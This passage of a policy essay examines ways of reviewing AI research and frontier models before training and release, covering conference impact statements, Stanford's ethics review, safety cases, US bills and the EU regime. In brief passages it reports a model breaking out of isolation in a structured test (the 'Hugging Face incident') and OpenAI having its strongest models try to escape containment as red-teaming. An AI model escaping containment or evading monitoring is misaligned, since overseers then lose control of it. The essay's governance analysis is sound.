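The idea of scaling up gradually comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred reforms in a limited part of society to sweeping change. Van de Poel favours it partly because he expects technologies to have surprising effects however carefully people try to predict them. Prediction can also draw attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet.

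The flattering version of GPT-4o shows how the conditions might apply. OpenAI monitored the update and was willing to reverse it, but the two-day rollout was hardly gradual, and users had little chance to influence the experiment. Withdrawing can be even harder at work. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to employees, who may have to resign to avoid a system their manager has chosen.

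Van de Poel presents the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and he allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever applies the framework. A company and its critics could easily disagree about which tests are "reasonable" before release. If a parliament had to approve every new chatbot model, many would be out of date before it voted, so democratic approval is more practical for the general rules of a rollout than for each update.

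### Impact statements at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can ask about its effects before accepting it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring papers to include a statement of their broader impact, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that funding bodies tend to ask only about benefits to society, so applicants have little reason to mention risks.

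A useful statement about basic research is difficult to write. Someone who finds a way to train models 5% faster has made every use of them slightly cheaper, from cancer research to fraud, and can say little else about the effects. *Atomist or holist*, an article on AI ethics, lists other problems with the statements, including a lack of guidance and of a clear purpose. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harms. They may answer no and explain why.

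Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethical review. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether flags change research, Nishi and colleagues studied another large conference, ICLR, because it publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Reviewers there flagged 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of those 1,857 and compared each with the original.

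| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% had therefore changed the research itself, for example by removing identifying details from data or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. If each of four reviewers at the next conference independently has a 25% chance of noticing a problem, an author who ignores it has a 32% chance that none of them will mention it.

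Some flags are mistaken, and some concern precautions that the authors had already taken, so these figures do not mean that authors ignored a real problem in 83% of cases. The study also does not count projects that researchers gave up because of a flag. It found no confirmed later version of 1,411 flagged papers. If flags ended even 10% of those projects, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that changed their methods. Some of those 76 may also have changed for unrelated reasons.

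Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any concerns flagged in earlier submissions. This would take little effort and make those concerns harder to avoid. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while researchers can still change how they collect data. That would probably do more good, but a conference would have to persuade researchers to submit plans long before they had results.

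Companies can ask their own researchers to assess the effects of their work, but these assessments may change nothing. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes a template for them and warns that users may wrongly believe they have thought of every harm, or may do nothing about the harms they find. Companies could also use the template to look responsible. A conference has little power to prevent this, since it can reject a paper but cannot stop a company from using the method in a product.

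### Making a grant depend on the review

Reviewers have more influence, and at an earlier stage, when funding depends on their review. In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review, and one of the university's main AI funding programmes agreed to release grants only after researchers had completed it.

Applicants describe the main risks their project poses to society and how they will design the project to reduce those risks. The funding programme first judges the proposals on scientific merit. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads the proposals the programme wants to fund, and may raise further risks, ask for more detail or suggest new collaborators. For example, software that helps colleges prevent students from dropping out might learn to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep. The researchers could bring in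 someone who studies disadvantaged students and test whether the software works for those students too. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent all the large ones and 29% of the small ones back to the researchers at least once, according to Bernstein and colleagues. All the researchers surveyed afterwards were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

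The survey was small. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's website gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the first figure, which implies that about 26 people answered and 15 of them reported an influence. People who want future grants from the same programme may also hesitate to criticise its rules. More importantly, "influenced" could mean anything from collecting new data to rewriting a paragraph, and the ICLR study suggests that researchers find rewriting much easier. A stronger evaluation would compare what reviewed and unreviewed projects did.

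Later evidence comes mostly from the people who run the review. Stanford's AI institute and scholars from the review told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common concerns were bias, raised in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequalities (60%). These percentages don't measure how much harm the review prevented.

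In a more informative case from the letter, a team wanted to build a program that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the review's template, the researchers realised that someone could use the program to design poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. This led the review's staff to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. So researchers can foresee at least some dangerous uses if someone makes them think about it, although finding a good safeguard may take much longer.

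How much researchers can foresee also depends on how far the project has advanced. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* argues that the method of ethical assessment should depend on how mature a technology is, because early projects lack the information needed for detailed judgements about consequences. A toxicity predictor has a fairly clear use from the start, while a faster training method may not. If a review panel asked both teams for equally detailed forecasts, the second team would have to guess at much of its answer.

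The review also takes time and expertise. The Stanford group suggests that funders could save effort by adding one or two people to their existing panels instead of creating separate ones. But a panel that controls money can discourage unpopular research as well as dangerous research, especially if applicants avoid topics they expect it to dislike. Stanford reduces this risk by using the panel mainly to advise researchers and leaving the final decision to the funder.

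A review before the project starts also cannot show whether researchers keep their promises. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that reviewers should also examine research afterwards. Researchers would have more reason to build the safeguards they promised if they knew someone would check for them later. Funders could check a random tenth of projects at little cost.

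The biggest limitation is that most of the strongest models come from companies that do not need a university's grants. Microsoft has had a fairly broad ethics review for its researchers since 2013, but Bernstein and colleagues describe such reviews as rare. They suggest that companies could make other resources, such as permission to hire, depend on a review. At a company that trains large models, the obvious choice would be computing time.

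### Holding back results

Researchers can also complete a project and keep some of it secret, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes how they changed a model that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They published a warning but left out some details of the method.

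Secrecy works only until somebody else makes the same discovery. If three other groups working independently each have an even chance of making it within six months, the chance that none will is only 1 in 8. A delay is therefore most useful when people can quickly protect themselves. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the repair then protects everyone who installs it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that this reasoning may not apply to AI. A company can repair a bug in its code, but there may be no quick repair for people's tendency to trust a familiar voice on the phone. Publishing a method for imitating voices could therefore help criminals much more than their victims, even after a long delay.

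Secrecy can also serve a company's commercial interests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size or training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason had mattered. People could still use GPT-4, so the secrecy did not slow its spread, but it did make a product with millions of users harder for independent researchers to study.

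Withholding is easiest to justify for details that would mainly help someone do harm, such as a list of new poisons. Journals could limit the burden on other researchers by closely reviewing only risky work. *Emerging technologies and research ethics*, a study of journals' policies, lists options that include a separate review process based on a paper's risks and likely consequences.

### Peer review of a model

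Most companies announce a new model in a document they write themselves. In September 2025 the journal Nature published a paper on DeepSeek's R1 after eight experts had reviewed it, and called R1 the first major large language model to go through peer review. An editorial in the same issue urged other companies to do the same, arguing that independent reviewers could counter exaggerated claims in an industry where companies often choose which test results to publish.

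The reviewers improved what the public knew about R1. According to the editorial, they pointed out that the paper lacked information on safety tests, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek responded by adding a section on how it had tested the model's safety and compared it with rivals. It also gave more detail about its training data.

But R1 had been available to download since January, so the review could not have kept a dangerous model from the public. Reviewers also mostly judge the tests a paper reports, and seldom run a full set of their own. The process is slow too. The paper came out about eight months after R1's release, and the best model usually loses its lead much sooner than that.

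A journal could speed up its review by assessing the testing method before the company finishes the model. Some medical journals already judge trial plans before the results exist and promise to publish the results whatever they are. Doing the same for AI tests would make it harder for a company to drop a test that its model had failed. The company would still have to volunteer, and DeepSeek may have had more to gain from volunteering than a company whose claims people already believed.

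### Safety cases before training continues

The review mechanism that comes closest to covering frontier models is the safety case, which a company has proposed for itself. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify putting a system into service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers should also explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

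In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work towards. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors the run. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run.

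Under the proposal, once training resumes, the run stops automatically if staff do not respond in time to a high-priority alarm. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a procedure for pausing every run that depends on that safety case. After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

The automatic stop is probably the most useful part for incidents like the one in July, because OpenAI had warning signs but did not act on them. It would shorten the response lag even if nobody had predicted what the models would do. A written argument might have helped less, because before July it would probably have relied on the isolation that later failed, unless whoever wrote the dissenting report had known about the warning signs.

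OpenAI concedes that a safety case for an AI model cannot yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Much of the case therefore has to rest on containing the model. By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolated system, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

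The company said in the same November post that it had introduced safety cases, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases. The requirements could also slow safety research, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. But the September proposal covers only frontier runs, so researchers could keep experimenting with smaller models without writing a safety case each time.

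The value of the vetoes is harder to judge. Suppose three leaders each have a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run. If they decide independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one stops it. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, which loses money and time when a run stops. If this makes them always reach the same decision, the chance remains 50%, however many leaders have a veto. The proposal would let auditors see enough to check the safety case, but it does not give them a veto. One independent outsider with a veto might prevent more dangerous runs than several additional executives.

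## Reviewing AI systems before release

OpenAI's own executives would hold the vetoes it has proposed over training, and companies mostly make their own decisions about releases too. In December 2026 no American law required a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But outsiders have begun to test models and audit companies, and the US government has pressed or ordered companies to hold models back.

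### Companies that check themselves

In the lightest form of review, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. State laws mostly require the developer to document this process. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework explaining how they look for and reduce serious risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements.

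A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, but the company can still promise very little. What companies must report as an incident depends on how the law defines one. The laws in California and New York generally require actual harm, such as an injury or property damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm. Regulators would learn more under the draft's approach, because an AI agent that nearly shuts down a hospital's computers reveals the same fault as one that does shut them down.

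The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies mainly on the companies. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the company's board reads the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January 2027.

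Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. But Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking them. That would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. The Accord also doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it, however fast their products spread.

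### Outside evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. The companies volunteered, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, extended this voluntary approach. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that it could not have done so without a supporting law from Congress.

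The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what the government tests for, but it also prevents other researchers from pointing out what the tests miss, and customers cannot tell what it means that a model has been reviewed.

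The voluntary review may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from think tanks with different politics, both argue that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice.

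If the Fable order is a form of licensing, it is a poor one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the order for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and for coming after customers already had the model. Without a written standard, a company can't design its model to comply.

A 30-day review would damage a developer's competitive position mainly if its rivals avoided the review, which is a good argument against making it voluntary. A model typically leads Epoch AI's capability index for about seven weeks. If one company waited 30 days and its rivals did not, a model that would have led for 49 days would lead for only 19. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and a company that waited that long alone would usually never have led. If every company waited 30 days, they would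 release their models in the same sequence as before, and a leading model would still typically lead for about seven weeks.

Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that evaluation groups say an independent assessment often needs and about five times as many as SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra.

Evaluators could shorten the delay before release by starting earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could begin testing while a model is in training and could see results a company would rather not publish. If they finished half of a 30-day review before training ended, the review would delay release by only 15 days. But a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026)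 argues that Congress should therefore require independent monitors at every such company.

### Required audits and powers to intervene

Illinois has gone further than the other states with SB 315, which requires independent compliance audits every year from 2028. The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands about seven times a year, so an annual audit can't examine each leading model before release and can only check the company's process for testing them.

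The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would divide the review of very large AI developers between two kinds of reviewer. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, private organisations licensed by the government would judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, and an auditor would certify that the developer follows it. If a company promised to test each model for two hours and always did so, the auditor would have to certify it, but the licensed organisation should reject the framework.

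*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish certain information and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a framework and have a yearly audit.

California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries if they chose to get a certificate from an approved private body.

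The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on them. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order the company to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order could work nearly as well as a veto for a model that runs on the company's own servers, if the Commission acted within days, but it would come too late for a model whose weights had been published.

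In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would probably not have applied to that incident. It excludes incidents during structured tests, and the break-in began in one, with a model OpenAI had not released.

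### Licensing bills

Proposals to license AI models predate the current bills. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models if the developers tested the models before deployment (Office of Sen. Blumenthal). In 2025 they introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced models. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed that bill or any other requiring review of frontier models.

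Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act that month. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed the deadline.

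This resembles American drug law before 1962, when a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected before a deadline. That system kept thalidomide off the market, so a review with a deadline can work, but its effectiveness depends on how fast the agency is. If the NSA can finish one review every 20 days but developers submit a model every ten, about half of the models would eventually reach the market without a finished review.

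*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, based on tests by independent organisations. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before employees use them, and would let the Commerce Secretary refuse a release.

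Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest measure, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent rate, a different model would take the lead about ten times in that period.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would license both AI companies and their models. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

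The president opposes binding rules on AI and could veto even a popular bill. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* argues that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which looks much harder.

### What makes approval work for drugs

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to experiment on a new product before marketing it, then uses the results to decide whether the company may market all or part of it. People who call for an "FDA for AI" often mean only that somebody should be able to block a release.

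Both the experiments and the veto are necessary. Many governments make new businesses pay a fee or fill in a form before they open, but this involves no experiment. The FDA inspects food, but mostly doesn't have to approve it before it is sold. When a regulator combines experiments with a veto, companies run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. Drug companies also make most of their profit from their newest products, so they have good reason to be honest about this year's drug if they want the next one approved.

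Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, lists conditions that allow this system to work. Frontier models meet them less well than drugs do:

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model with many versions and adaptations |
| A company to hold responsible | The firm that applies for approval | The developer, but also firms that adapt or deploy the model |
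| Known harms with measurable probabilities | Mostly, as with liver damage | Often not |
| Development and tests that the regulator can see | Companies register drugs before testing them on people | Companies can keep training and tests private unless a law says otherwise |
| A manageable number of producers | Many, but few for any one disease | Few at the frontier, though cheap adaptation could add many more |

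### Why frontier models may fit badly

One problem with reviewing AI systems is that developers may update a model during a trial, which weakens the evidence about the final version. Suppose 3,000 people use a model during a trial and none comes to serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of serious harm is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if the developer replaced the model five times, so that 500 people used each of six versions, the results for the final version show only that its rate is probably below 6 in 1,000. A regulator could combine the results from all six versions, but only after establishing that the versions were similar enough.

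The regulator also has to decide which models to review. Developers can adapt a large model cheaply by training a small set of additional numbers. Suppose an agency has 400 weeks of staff time a year. If it reviews ten models, each gets 40 weeks. If it also reviews 1,990 adaptations, each model or adaptation gets one working day, and the staff will probably miss a dangerous one. But if it ignores adaptations, somebody could add a dangerous ability to an approved model without review. Carpenter suggests a standard set of tests that the regulator can adjust for new variants.

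Unknown harms are a deeper problem. Suppose a drug has three possible serious side effects, with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05%. If no patient can suffer more than one, the total risk is 0.35%. Doctors can calculate this total only because they know which side effects to include. Sometimes people can list the possible harms but not attach probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. With frontier AI, Carpenter thinks, regulators may not even be able to complete the list, so any total they calculate is only a minimum. They would have to imagine failures that have never happened, a task he calls "speculative pathology". He points out that medicine needed a century or more to learn what usually goes wrong with drugs.

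Carpenter also worries that AI risks may be transmissible. An AI agent that plants malicious code could harm people who have never used it, whereas one patient's liver damage does not spread to the next. Developers may also pass on an older model's faults by training new models on its answers. If harm spreads in these ways, a trial that compares users with non-users would understate it, because some of the harm would reach the non-users. Carpenter admits that regulators already deal with some transmissible risks, such as infections from biological medicines, but specialists mostly know which warning signs to look for in those cases.

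One could reply that AI tests are more like financial regulators' stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a crisis and don't need thousands of similar cases. Carpenter accepts that this would reduce the problem. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company releases a product, so somebody would still have to decide which result should block a model. Bank supervision also needs many people, with more than 60,000 bank examiners employed by American government agencies in 2022.

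Carpenter acknowledges that approval is still possible despite these difficulties. He thinks governments can try parts of the system and drop them if they fail, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. In the abstract of a later version (Carpenter 2024), he adds that better testing methods could overcome some of the difficulties.

### Approval as a way to get evidence

Carpenter asks whether regulators know enough about AI for approval to work, but *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American research institute AI Now Institute, argues that regulators came to know so much about drugs through the approval process. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who observed that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers have few such reasons, and some have good commercial reasons to reveal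 as little as possible.

AI Now thinks a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, because the company can't earn anything from it until the company cooperates. Large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and have about $35 million a day left. A month without permission to sell would cost the same company over $1.6 billion.

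This reply answers some of Carpenter's points well. A regulator can make companies register their models and share their test results, just as the FDA made drug companies register their trials. Carpenter says regulation partly created the conditions that drug approval depends on. But a company can't report the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of, so compulsory testing would only slowly fill the gap in the list of harms.

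AI Now largely agrees with Carpenter about general-purpose models. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style approval best suits finished applications, because testers can check whether a product works for a particular task. It wants, at minimum, clear documentation of the underlying models, including their training data. A hospital regulator who knew what data a model was trained on could much better test a diagnostic tool built on it.

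AI Now would also make developers prove that their products are useful. This is reasonable for a tool sold to detect cancer, since a useless one wastes money and delays treatment. But people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, and a regulator who demanded proof for each would keep useful products off the market, as the American drug law of 1962 probably did.

### How the forms of review compare

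| Rule or proposal | Who reviews | Main evidence | Time before release | Can the reviewer refuse? | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | The developer | Its own safety framework | No set period | No outside reviewer | Computing power, with revenue for the heavier duties |
| White House Accord | The developer, plus an auditor it chooses | Whether internal controls work | No set period | No | Having signed |
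| Executive Order 14409 | The US government | Access to the model | Up to 30 days | Not officially | Not public |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with checks by the Commission | Tests and measures to reduce risk | No set period | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | Mainly computing power, sometimes reach |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private organisations and auditors | The framework, and whether the company follows it | Yearly audits | The government can block dangerous models | Computing power, revenue and spending |
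| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | Access to the model and the developer's tests | 30 to 60 days | Generally, unless it misses the deadline | Models that Commerce Department rules cover |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent organisations and a new regulator | Tests of the model | Until approval | Yes | Advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests against federal standards | Can begin during development | Yes | Advanced models |

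None of these rules is triggered by how quickly an AI system spreads. The closest is a provision of the SAFE AI Act that would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, but it doesn't address how fast people adopt them.

Using computing power to decide which models need review has the advantage that developers know the figure before release. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and Carpenter cites research suggesting that better methods can draw frontier abilities out of smaller models. Capability matters more to a reviewer, but measuring it requires testing a model before anyone knows whether it needs a full review. A short compulsory check for every large model, followed by a longer one for those with worrying results, would solve this problem.

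Revenue is a poor test for deciding which fast-spreading products a law should cover. The Kill Switch Act bases coverage on what a system earned in the previous year. If a new model counts as a new system, it has earned nothing, so the law would not cover it in its first months, when it may gain hundreds of millions of users.

### Who can be trusted to review

An auditor that a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to risk next year's contract. The Cato Institute defends this arrangement because it avoids government licensing of auditors and leaves technical judgements to specialists. The FRONTIER Act would keep private reviewers but let the government license them, so that a reviewer that approved everything could lose its licence. A regulator could also assign reviewers at random and pay them from a common fund, which would make them much less tempted to please a particular client.

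Government reviewers can also face financial and political pressure. AI Now warns that the FDA depends on fees from drug companies and must regularly account to them for its budget. The James Madison Institute expects any power to block models to become a political weapon. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic at the time of the Fable order, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or hurt the company. Published standards, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a court would make this power harder to abuse. American courts might require these safeguards anyway if they decided that releasing a model is a form of speech.

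### Too few experts

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that if developers may release a model whenever CAISI runs out of time, a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations would be effective only if the agency had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. The thalidomide-era deadline suggests the same point.

The Foundation for American Innovation would solve this with private verifiers, arguing that the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. Gottheimer replies that outside testers also have too little capacity, and that they lack the security clearances needed to replace the government. Both may be right about different tests. A private laboratory can check whether a chatbot flatters people, but only officials with access to secret intelligence can judge whether a model's answers could reveal too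 much about a particular weapon. Dividing the work this way would let the few government experts focus on the most dangerous abilities.

### The advantage to large companies

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. A $10 million review would equal 1% of a developer's $1 billion budget, but twice a start-up's $5 million budget. AI Now, which is much more supportive of regulation, agrees that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition between drug companies.

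Supporters reply that thresholds spare small firms, and the start-up in the example does fall far below the FRONTIER Act's limits for audits. But the thresholds also create a gap, because a small company could adapt a powerful model for almost nothing. According to Carpenter's analysis, approval is easier when there are few producers, so the concentration that worries Ferguson would also let a regulator keep track of everyone. If cheap adaptation spreads frontier abilities to thousands of developers, the market will be more competitive, but approving each model may become unworkable.

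### Foreign competition

Stratfor warned in June 2026 that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A regulator can partly address this problem by applying the same rules to foreign companies that sell in the United States, as the FDA does with foreign drugs. That protects American companies at home, but not in other countries or against models that people download.

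The longer a country reviews AI models before release, the more of its lead it loses. If developers keep working on the next model while the government examines the current one, a 30-day review makes every release 30 days late, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. A month's delay would use up about a quarter of the four-month lead that the best closed models had over downloadable ones in May 2026. A six-month review would erase that lead and leave the reviewing country two months behind.

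Carpenter also sees a danger that laboratories may move to countries where requirements cost less to meet. He thinks agreement between governments would matter far more for AI than it does for medicines because the risks could cross borders. A bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, but an AI model approved by one careless government could attack computers anywhere.
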